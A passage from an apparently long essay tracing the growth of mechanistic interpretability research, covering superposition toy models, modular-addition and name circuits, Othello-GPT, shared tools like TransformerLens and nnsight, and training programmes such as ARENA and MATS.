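The pentagon is less tidy. In a regular pentagon with directions of length one, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and the others 144, so the overlaps are 0.31 and −0.81. When only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). Adding −0.31 to each number and applying the ReLU gives (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is the right feature at reduced strength. Longer directions would restore the strength. But if the first and third features are both present, each with a value of 1, the same calculation gives (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0), which contains only the second feature, even though that feature wasn't in the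 input.

So the pentagon is useful only if features rarely occur together. At 90 per cent sparsity, two or more of the five features are present in about 8 per cent of inputs, compared with 26 per cent at 80 per cent sparsity.

An even smaller case, with two features and one dimension, shows why the best arrangement can change abruptly. Each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S. The first has importance 1 and the second a lower importance I, and the constants, b, are left out. Dropping the second feature gives an average loss of I·p/3, because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages a third. Storing the two in opposite directions causes no loss unless both are present, which happens with probability p², so the average loss is (1 + I)·p²/6. Halving p halves the first loss but cuts the second to a quarter. Overlap is therefore better whenever p is below 2I/(1 + I). If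 the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, this happens at a sparsity above roughly 82 per cent.

Elhage and colleagues found such switches in trained models as well and called them phase changes. This gave them some hope, because if superposition has a sharp boundary, it may be possible to train a model without superposition.

The toy models could also compute with overlapping features. In one experiment, 40 neurons had to output the absolute values of 100 features, although the obvious design uses two neurons per feature. When the features were dense, each neuron served a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, like some neurons in InceptionV1.

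### One problem for many people

*Toy Models of Superposition* gave a name and a definition to a problem that had been vague. Elhage and colleagues said that any method for listing all the features in a model would count as solving superposition, and they described several approaches. One was to train models that don't use superposition, though these would probably perform worse. Another was to train an ordinary model and then search for the many overlapping directions in its activations, as sparse autoencoders later did. A third was to train a model with less superposition and then decode what remained. They also listed open questions, such as whether anyone could devise a statistical test for superposition.

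Studying the problem also took few resources, because the models were tiny. People at three other organisations replicated parts of the paper from an early draft before it came out. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI found the results "surprisingly easy to replicate". Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, found that the boundaries between regimes looked quite different when he replaced the ReLU with other functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, without the constants, and showed that part of the boundary was gradual. Elhage and colleagues wrote that Redwood's analysis had "significantly advanced" their own understanding. This is fairly direct evidence of complementarity, though it comes from people Anthropic had invited to comment because they already shared the interest.

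Other researchers then built on the equation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes several of these papers. Scherlis and colleagues (2022) asked how a model should divide a limited capacity among its features, and found that the less important ones tend to share neurons. Hänni and colleagues proved that superposition can help a network carry out many small computations efficiently, which the experiment with absolute values had only suggested. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly extended the study of overlap from features to the connections between them. Two unrelated features can appear connected merely because their directions overlap. They came to see these false connections as a central obstacle to explaining a model in general, as opposed to its behaviour on one example.

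All of this work would have been harder to begin without the toy model. But it is hard to say how much effort the model saved, because mathematicians had studied similar problems for years under the name of compressed sensing, and someone might have applied their results to interpretability anyway.

### How far the toy resembles a real model

Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" which of their toy model results would generalise to real networks. They expected superposition to carry over, but were much less sure about the neat geometric shapes. In most of their experiments the features occur independently and are all equally sparse, whereas in a language model features such as "French text" and "French grammar" would often occur together. The toy model also mostly just has to reproduce its input, while a real network has to compute a different output from it.

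Their main argument for realism was that the toy model matched what people had seen elsewhere. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and presumably rarer. That is encouraging, but *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed polysemantic neurons can also arise incidentally, from noise or from the way a network is trained, even when there is no shortage of dimensions. Finding a neuron with several meanings therefore isn't enough to show superposition.

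The toy model also assumes that features are directions. Since the input enters through Wx, every feature is a direction from the start, so the model's results cannot show that real networks work this way. Elhage and colleagues expected that they do because networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and because a later layer can pick out a direction in a single step. They considered one alternative, in which a single number stores two values, one in its leading digits and the other in the rest, but judged that such codes would be hard to learn and rarely worth the extra neurons. Within two months, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposed regions of activation space as an alternative to directions and identified linearity as perhaps its most basic disagreement with the toy model.

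### Features that are not single directions

The assumption is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and attributes the rise to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Many of these papers justify a method by assuming the hypothesis is true. A shared assumption helps results fit together, but if it is false, many of those results will be wrong too.

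The survey separates a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The weak version has a lot of support. Researchers have found single directions for features such as sentiment and a model's refusal to answer, and changing the activations along them changes the behaviour. A linear representation can look nonlinear if researchers test for the wrong feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, simple linear tests identified black and white pieces with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When Neel Nanda and colleagues tested instead for which pieces belonged to the player about to move, accuracy reached 99 per cent.

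Some apparent exceptions to the linear representation hypothesis have not been explained away. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that an older type of network stored the positions of tokens in concentric layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version of the hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers. Other studies describe *feature manifolds*, which are curves or surfaces in activation space along which a concept varies. The best-known example is the days of the week, which lie in calendar order around a circle. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) compared several shapes for models' knowledge of geography and found that a sphere fitted best.

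Recent work on this circle makes it a weaker counterexample than it first seemed. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, studied three language models and reported their main results from Llama-3.1-8B. They moved an activation around the circle at a constant speed, starting from an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. They also looked for something that might fill the gaps between days, such as the time of day. Naming an hour moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and pushing the activation along the circle hardly affected the hour the model predicted. They concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring.

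*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes a related argument in defence of the view that features are single directions. It took twelve ordinary features for months from a sparse autoencoder and recovered a geometric pattern from how strongly each one was active, without using their directions. A circle in a plot is therefore compatible with a model that stores only single directions.

A curve that a model uses in a calculation is harder to explain this way. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes work by Gurnee and colleagues on a model that has to break lines of text at a fixed width. The model represents its running character count along a curve, and attention heads twist that curve to compare the count with the line width. A method that searches only for separate directions would probably split such a curve into pieces, and a researcher would then have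 to recognize that the pieces form one curve.

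## 2022 to 2023: small models as cheap places to experiment

The toy models of superposition were so small that outside teams could rebuild them from an early draft. Over the next two years, many more people used small networks to test ideas with little compute. Some trained a tiny transformer on an artificial task, while others studied one narrow ability of GPT-2 small, which had been trained on real text.

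### What it cost to start

OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-2 small in 2019. The model has about 124 million parameters, which take up half a gigabyte at four bytes each and fit easily in the 24 gigabytes of memory on a good gaming graphics card. Interpretability research on a finished model mostly involves running it and changing its intermediate values, which needs far less computing than training. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNsight and NDIF* that a model with 530 billion parameters, by contrast, needs a terabyte of graphics memory spread over many devices. Researchers then have to make their experiments work across all of those devices.

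Training a small model from scratch was also within reach. The first two parameter counts below are calculated from the published dimensions.

| Model | Parameters | Training |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer for modular addition | about 0.2 million | 40,000 passes over some 3,800 sums |
| Othello-GPT | about 25 million | 20 million artificial games |
| GPT-2 small | about 124 million | by 2024, 90 minutes and $20 on eight data-centre graphics processors |

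The last figure comes from Willison (2024), who described a training program by Andrej Karpathy. Prices in 2022 were presumably higher. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (Thomas, 2025) describes training a model of about 163 million parameters at home on a single RTX 3090 gaming card.

Experiments on small models were inexpensive, but the results were publishable for other reasons too. An artificial task has a known right answer for every input, so a researcher can compare a proposed algorithm with the network's behaviour on all of them. By 2022 a newcomer could also copy the form of earlier work, which was to pick one behaviour, find the parts of the network that produce it and test the account by changing those parts.

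### Addition on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received two numbers and an equals sign, and scored each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

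The network soon got every training sum right but nearly all unseen sums wrong, so it had evidently memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to almost 100 per cent. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of late jump in 2022 and called it *grokking*, but nobody knew what happened inside the network during it.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. It stores each number as the cosine and sine of an angle, so it can't simply add the angles. It relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

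cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

For example, 7 + 8 can be worked out on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. The 7 is at 210 degrees, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of −0.5. The 8 is at 240 degrees, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87. The first identity gives a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with those values is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, which is correct because 15 hours come to 3 on a clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. Here 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

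With 113 positions on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network avoids these near-ties by using several circles at once. The model that the researchers studied most closely used five, on which a step from one number to the next covers 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn. Each circle still gives some wrong answers almost the top score, but they are different answers on each circle. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answers on either side of it about −2.

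The evidence for this account is unusually complete. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one circle. When the researchers replaced those neurons with the formula, the error rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy didn't change. Removing the five frequencies from the output reduced the network to guessing. Keeping only those frequencies cut the error by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output seems to have been mostly noise.

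Nanda and colleagues then used the account to explain grokking. They went back through the training run and measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. The circuit had formed gradually between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor. Accuracy jumped afterwards, when weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers.

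Three of the paper's five authors were independent researchers, and they released their code in a notebook so that others could rerun the work. But Neel Nanda, who did most of the work, had already worked with Chris Olah's team at Anthropic, and thanked them for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened". Cheap computing removed one barrier for newcomers but not others. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, and its measures applied only to this task.

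Other researchers could reuse the set-up directly. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which appeared a month later, extended the analysis from modular addition to other operations with a similar structure, to test whether different networks learn the same algorithm. The results from this line of work are not encouraging for universality. As *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts, Zhong and colleagues found networks that had learned a different method for modular addition, which they called "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock", and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings is enough to change the circuit, and looks for a more abstract description that would cover all the resulting circuits.

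Some of the apparent variety came from the researchers' tools. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime had found a mix of every frequency and concluded that networks multiply in a less readable way than they add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 113 and found the familiar clock after relabelling each number as a power of one fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, because 2 × 6 = 12 leaves 5 when divided by 7. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents, which the network does on a circle.

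### Choosing the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a behaviour that GPT-2 small had learned from ordinary text, rather than an artificial task such as modular addition. Given an opening such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", a task they called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher score than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average margin of 3.56 points.

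Their main tools were forms of *activation patching*, in which a researcher copies internal values from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on the sentence about Mary and John, then on the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as Anna, Peter and Susan. The researcher then reruns the first sentence, replacing one attention head's output with its output from the second. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, that head was carrying information the model needed. If nothing changes, the head probably didn't matter here, or something else made up for its loss.

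A head can affect the answer directly, by writing to the residual stream just before the final scores, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. Ordinary patching measures both effects together. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to separate them, building on a method that Vig and colleagues had brought to language models in 2020. Path patching overwrites the head's output only along chosen routes. Suppose patching a head cuts Mary's lead by 3 points, and patching only its direct route to the final scores cuts the lead by 2. The rest of the effect passes through later heads.

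The researchers started from the output and worked backwards. They looked first for heads that directly changed the scores, then for heads that changed those heads, and so on. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of head | Acts at | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | Records that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | Finds the first "John" and passes on its position |
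| Induction | second "John" | Attends to "went" and passes on the same position |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises her score |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | Does the reverse and lowers her score |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

Broadly, the model detects that one name occurs twice, excludes it and copies the other name. The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. To check that name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

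Induction heads had appeared in print less than a year earlier, and Wang and colleagues saved work by identifying them in GPT-2 small with a test that Olsson and colleagues had published. But the heads weren't doing what the earlier papers had described. They pointed to the position of the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not find out how.

When the researchers disabled all three name movers at once, they were surprised to see Mary's lead fall by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which they called backup heads, had begun copying her name. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with spare parts. Whatever the cause, because backups exist, seeing no effect after removing a part is weak evidence that the part does nothing.

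### Testing the name circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. *Faithfulness* measures how well the circuit does the task on its own. They kept the 26 heads and replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about who is who but keeps the grammar. Mary's lead changed by 0.46 points, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full model's performance.

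A circuit can pass that test and still be incomplete. If a model has two identical circuits working side by side, for example, either can do the task alone. To test *completeness*, the researchers therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two responded alike. They responded alike when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when the researchers used a search program to find the most damaging combinations, the two differed by up to 3.09 points, almost the entire effect the researchers were trying to explain. The circuit did pass the third test, *minimality*, because every head made a difference of at least 1 per cent once the researchers had removed certain others.

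They also built a cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its lead differed from the full model's by only 0.1 points, so it scored better on faithfulness than the fuller circuit. Later papers often quote high faithfulness figures, but a high figure isn't enough to tell which of two explanations is better.

The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence about Mary between the two mentions of John, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John had no such effect. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also left the layers of ordinary neurons intact throughout, although the model fails the task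 without them.

### Othello-GPT and its second reading

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked in *Emergent World Representations* whether a model trained only to continue sequences forms an internal representation of whatever produced them. They used Othello, a board game in which a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. They trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After training, only 0.01 per cent of the next moves it predicted were illegal. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that open on one particular square did nearly as well on the full range of games.

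To look for a representation of the board inside the model, they trained *probes*, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can find features stored as directions. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, hardly better than on an untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe, a small network with one hidden layer, had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent.

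A probe may detect information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe's output showed a changed board. The model then mostly chose moves that were legal on the new board, even when no real game could have reached it. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board internally, in a nonlinear form. A nonlinear form would count against the idea, central to the work on superposition, that networks store features as directions.

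In March 2023, about five months later, Neel Nanda reported that the model represented the board linearly after all. He had noticed a neuron that responded to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse colours on even moves. The model was tracking each piece as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

That explains why the first linear probes failed. If a direction reads +1 for a square holding the current player's disc and −1 for one holding the opponent's, a black disc that stays in place reads +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A linear probe trained to detect black discs gets both values equally often, so it can't use them to tell black from white. The small network succeeded because it could combine the value with whose turn it was.

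Nanda wrote that the main results in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* took about 20 hours over a weekend. He thanked Kenneth Li for releasing the model, data and code, and said the project would have been impossible without them. He had also begun with a definite expectation, taken from *Toy Models of Superposition*, that the model had a linear representation. Olah had already predicted this in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, who expected the representation to be nonlinear.

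Nanda had tried his edits on only a few examples. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated them on 1,000 test positions. To flip a disc, they added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream, and the model made an average of 0.10 errors in listing the legal moves. It averaged 0.12 errors with the original method, which adjusted the activations in many small steps, and 2.72 with no edit.

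This is a good example of complementarity. One person overturned the interpretation in a six-person paper in a few days, and could do so only because the six had shared their materials. It is a weaker example of work by two separate groups, because Wattenberg worked on both papers. Nanda was also far from a typical newcomer, so his 20 hours are little guide to how long an average researcher would have needed.

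In the formula Y = A·N^β, cheap models and free weights raise A because they help even a lone researcher get more done. They could also raise β if each new researcher leaves behind models and code that speed up others' work. The Othello reanalysis shows that this can happen, but one example isn't enough to tell how often it did or whether it happened more as the field grew.

From about the middle of a game onwards, Othello-GPT often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it must also have had a method that didn't rely on the complete linear board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) tested smaller versions and found that a model with one layer and one head still played legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Probes could read a board from the one-layer models, but editing that board didn't properly change their moves. With four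 layers and one head, the edits worked much as they had in the original model.

### Do the findings carry over?

The models people used in practice soon became far more capable than these testbeds. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest open-weight model studied in each of 184 papers from a survey of interpretability research. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent had studied no model that scored above 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Much better open models were available by then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attributed the gap to the engineering needed to work with large models, which their own software was meant to reduce.

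Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that work on small models carries over to large ones only if the large ones contain similar features and circuits, a property called universality.

The evidence is mixed and rather thin. Induction heads also appear in much larger models. The name circuit was less clear in GPT-2 medium, one size up from GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that a few heads there directly affected the answer, but some of them didn't attend to either name. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 small because so many people have studied it, but warns that it may work in a qualitatively different way from larger models trained on more data. Its other three models have between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. For Othello, *Revisiting the Othello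 World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found further support for an internal representation of the board, though it tested these bigger models on the same toy game.

The design of a model's attention layers may be a bigger obstacle to interpretation than its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six models and found that this design predicted how readable a circuit was better than the number of parameters did. In GPT-2, each attention head has its own keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share them to save memory. Circuits in those models were concentrated in one or two heads, and removing those heads cleanly disabled the circuits, while circuits in models with the older design were spread out and harder to disable. With only six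 models, other differences between them could explain the result. But if it holds, the redundancy that complicated analysis of the name circuit may be partly specific to the older design.

Researchers were still using the name circuit in 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study the model's mistakes, and reported 79.7 per cent accuracy for GPT-2 small. This is lower than the original 99.3 per cent, probably because the original measure only compared the two names, while the model can say something else. The circuit explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", which is only part of why it says "Mary".

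The circuit is also now too well known to be a reliable test for AI agents. Several groups are building agents to discover circuits on their own, and a known circuit gives them something to check an agent's answer against. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the other components from memory, including the numbers of particular heads. (GPT-5 credited the discovery to Anthropic, although most of the authors were at Redwood Research.) An agent that gives the right answer may therefore have only read about the circuit.

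### Small models built to be readable

More recently, researchers have trained small models to be easier to understand. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to zero during training, so that each part connects to only a few others. They looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Disabling a circuit's parts while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance, so the network seems to have had few spare parts that could take over.

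*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights in weight-sparse models, including the one by Gao and colleagues. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had meanings that could be stated and checked one at a time. The same was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. Small models take less compute to study, but evidently they aren't readable just because they are small.

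Nobody uses these sparse models for real work, so it is again unclear whether findings transfer to the models people do use. Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, linked by *bridges*, which are linear maps that convert one model's activations into the other's at a given layer. Training requires that text prediction still works when a computation starts in one model and crosses into the other partway through. In principle, a researcher could then find a feature in the readable sparse model, change it there and carry the change across to the ordinary one.

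## 2022 to 2026: shared software and training programmes

Researchers who changed the intermediate values of small models repeatedly wrote much the same code. In 2022 Neel Nanda began writing TransformerLens, a free software library that reduces this work to a few lines. Over the next few years he and others also helped newcomers enter the field, with support ranging from reading lists to paid research placements.

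### Reading and replacing any activation

PyTorch, the software in which most researchers build neural networks, lets a user attach a function called a *hook* to a component of a network. The function runs whenever the component does, and can read or change its output. But in the usual code for GPT-2, a whole attention layer is one component, and its output mixes the contributions of all 12 heads. To study a single head, a researcher had to find the right place in someone else's code, separate that head's values from the rest, and write more code to store them. The next model often had different names for its parts, so the researcher had to redo much of this work.

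TransformerLens rebuilds published models in a common form and names every intermediate value. For example, "blocks.9.attn.hook_z" holds what each head in the tenth layer (numbering starts at zero) has gathered from the tokens it attends to. In the example that accompanies TransformerLens, one command runs GPT-2 small on a sentence and returns the model's scores and all the named values. A user can also attach a function to any of these points to edit, remove or replace the values while the model runs. A short loop can then repeat the activation patching test on the sentence about Mary and John for all 144 heads.

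TransformerLens can only handle models that somebody has converted to its format. nnsight, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues released in 2024, works with a model's original code, so it also supports unusual designs. The user writes changes to the model's computation as ordinary PyTorch operations. nnsight records these as a list of linked steps, called an intervention graph, then carries them out when the model runs. The graph is much smaller than the model, so a researcher can send it over the internet to a computer that already has the model in memory.

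The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers free access to computers that can run large AI models. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed it with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The largest model named in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Many researchers share NDIF's 32 data-centre graphics processors.

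Figures on use are patchy. SourcePulse counted 2,593 stars for TransformerLens on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, about three years after the library began, probably around 2025. NDIF reports more than 850 for nnsight but gives no date. A star is only a bookmark, so neither number shows how many people use the software in research. The TransformerLens documentation now lists more than 9,000 models, many of them variants of one another. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, provides better evidence of the library's standing. In the winter of 2023–24, it asked participants to rate their technical skills and used the ability to work with TransformerLens as its example for mechanistic interpretability.

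### When a shared tool pays for itself

If a tool takes F months of work to build and saves s months on every project that uses it, it recovers the time spent building it after F/s projects. A tool that takes 12 months to build and saves half a month per project recovers that time after 24 projects.

Suppose also that each researcher would complete two projects a year and that the tool stays useful for three years. Each researcher then saves 6s months. In a field of N researchers, each person's share of the building time is F/N, so the net gain per person is 6s − F/N.

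| Researchers | Projects in three years | Net gain per person (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 90 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 600 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 3.0 |

A field of 15 people, roughly the size of the circuits project in early 2021, gets almost three-quarters of the maximum gain. Growing from 100 people to 1,000 gives each person only about three more days, so the increasing returns come mainly while the field is small.

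The size of the effect depends on s, the time the tool saves on each project. In this example the tool shortens a six-month project by half a month, so each researcher completes at most 9 per cent more projects, however large the field is. If it saved three months per project, output would double. There seems to be no good estimate of s for TransformerLens, and it probably varies a lot with the type of work. Somebody testing every head in GPT-2 small saves far more time than somebody proving theorems about superposition.

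Upkeep raises the break-even point, because new models keep appearing and each new design may need its own conversion. If upkeep takes half of one person's time for three years, the total work in the example rises from 12 months to 30, and the field needs 10 researchers to break even instead of four. Nanda later handed maintenance of TransformerLens to Joseph Bloom, one of his trainees at MATS. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Bloom went on to write a companion library for sparse autoencoders.

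People who use the same library can also run each other's code without rewriting it, which makes it easier to check or extend a result. The example leaves out this benefit, called complementarity, which could keep growing with the number of users, unlike the saving on building the software.

### Guides and a list of problems

By early 2023 Nanda had left Anthropic. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced him as an independent researcher who was "producing resources to help build the field of mechanistic interpretability".

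Some of these resources were aimed at people who thought they weren't qualified. Nanda and Smith wrote in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required", and listed the mathematics and programming a beginner would need. *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* put the guide into a sequence with tests for when to move on, and relied heavily on exercises that Callum McDougall had written for TransformerLens.

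At the end of 2022, Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* offered research questions to beginners who had finished the exercises and needed something to work on. The questions were grouped by theme, including toy language models, circuits in real models, algorithmic tasks, and superposition. These themes closely follow the papers of the previous two years. Nanda told the audience of a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, that the talk was partly "an ad" for the list.

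A list like this saves each beginner the work of finding a question, which is hard without experience. This one may also have led many people to work on similar problems, though there is little evidence either way. In July 2024 Nanda added a note to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* saying he no longer recommended it as a source of problems, partly because it left out sparse autoencoders. In the example above, a shorter useful life has the same effect as a smaller field, because the effort of making the list is spread over fewer projects.

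### ARENA and MATS

McDougall also founded ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, an intensive course in London. According to ARENA, the second run, in mid-2023, lasted six weeks and included mechanistic interpretability. By early 2026 the course had four core weeks, preceded by an optional week of basics. One core week was on transformers and interpretability, and the other three were on reinforcement learning, tests of language models, and a final project.

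In the interpretability week, participants use TransformerLens and replicate results from well-known papers on topics including induction heads, the name circuit and superposition. ARENA reported that the 29 people on the early 2026 course thought learning this material to the same standard alone would have taken an average of 3.2 weeks. On that estimate, a week of teaching saved the group about 64 weeks of study. Participants also rated their confidence in identifying circuits at 8.7 out of 10 afterwards, up from 4.2. These are their own guesses, made at the end of a course they had greatly enjoyed. More than half of them named mechanistic interpretability as their favourite part of the curriculum.

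ARENA trains people for AI safety jobs in general, and its report doesn't count research papers. It surveyed participants on the last day, when four were in hiring processes and about two dozen were applying for jobs or planning to. Only one of the four credited the hiring process directly to the course. ARENA says participants in earlier courses went on to places including MATS, the British government's AI Security Institute, and the safety organisations Apollo Research and METR, but it doesn't say how many went to each.

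MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) comes later in the route and places each scholar with an experienced researcher for about three months of full-time work. Mentors choose their own scholars, so the mix of topics depends heavily on which mentors MATS accepts. In the winter of 2023–24, 52 per cent of the scholars' final talks were about interpretability, and 37 per cent were about mechanistic interpretability in particular.

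| Programme | Applicants | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2023 | not given | 60 |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 |
| ARENA, autumn 2025 | about 280 | 27 |
| ARENA, early 2026 | about 370 | 29 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 |

MATS, one of the main programmes bringing people into the field, did not plan for interpretability to take such a large share. It worried that its choice of mentors might unintentionally steer AI safety research, since it had about 60 scholars and estimated that AI safety had about 500 technical researchers. In 2024 it judged mechanistic interpretability over-represented and planned to give it a smaller share of the next programme, though it noted that interest remained strong among both applicants and potential mentors.

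The clearest figures for mechanistic interpretability come from Nanda's group at MATS. Applicants spend about 12 hours on a research problem. Nanda explained in 2025, in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, that he takes about 32 of them for five weeks online, and that the eight or so who do best continue for 12 weeks in person. By then he had mentored 50 people in three years and supervised more than 30 papers, 15 of them at top conferences. Seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two were leading teams at the AI Security Institute.

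Across all topics, MATS counted more than 450 researchers and 115 papers by 2025. If both counts cover the same kinds of papers, about a quarter came from Nanda's group, although he had mentored only about a ninth of the researchers. His scholars may have been unusually able, or his supervision unusually good. Free models and ready-made software may also make papers quicker to write in mechanistic interpretability than in other parts of AI safety.

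### Who paid, and for what

Most of ARENA's known support came from four grants, totalling about $1.4 million, from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. An early grant, which Open Philanthropy lists without a date, was for $18,800. A second, for $98,186, followed in November 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2026). Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a third, made in July 2024, for £245,895 (about $318,000). The largest, for £817,200 (about $1 million), appears in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025).

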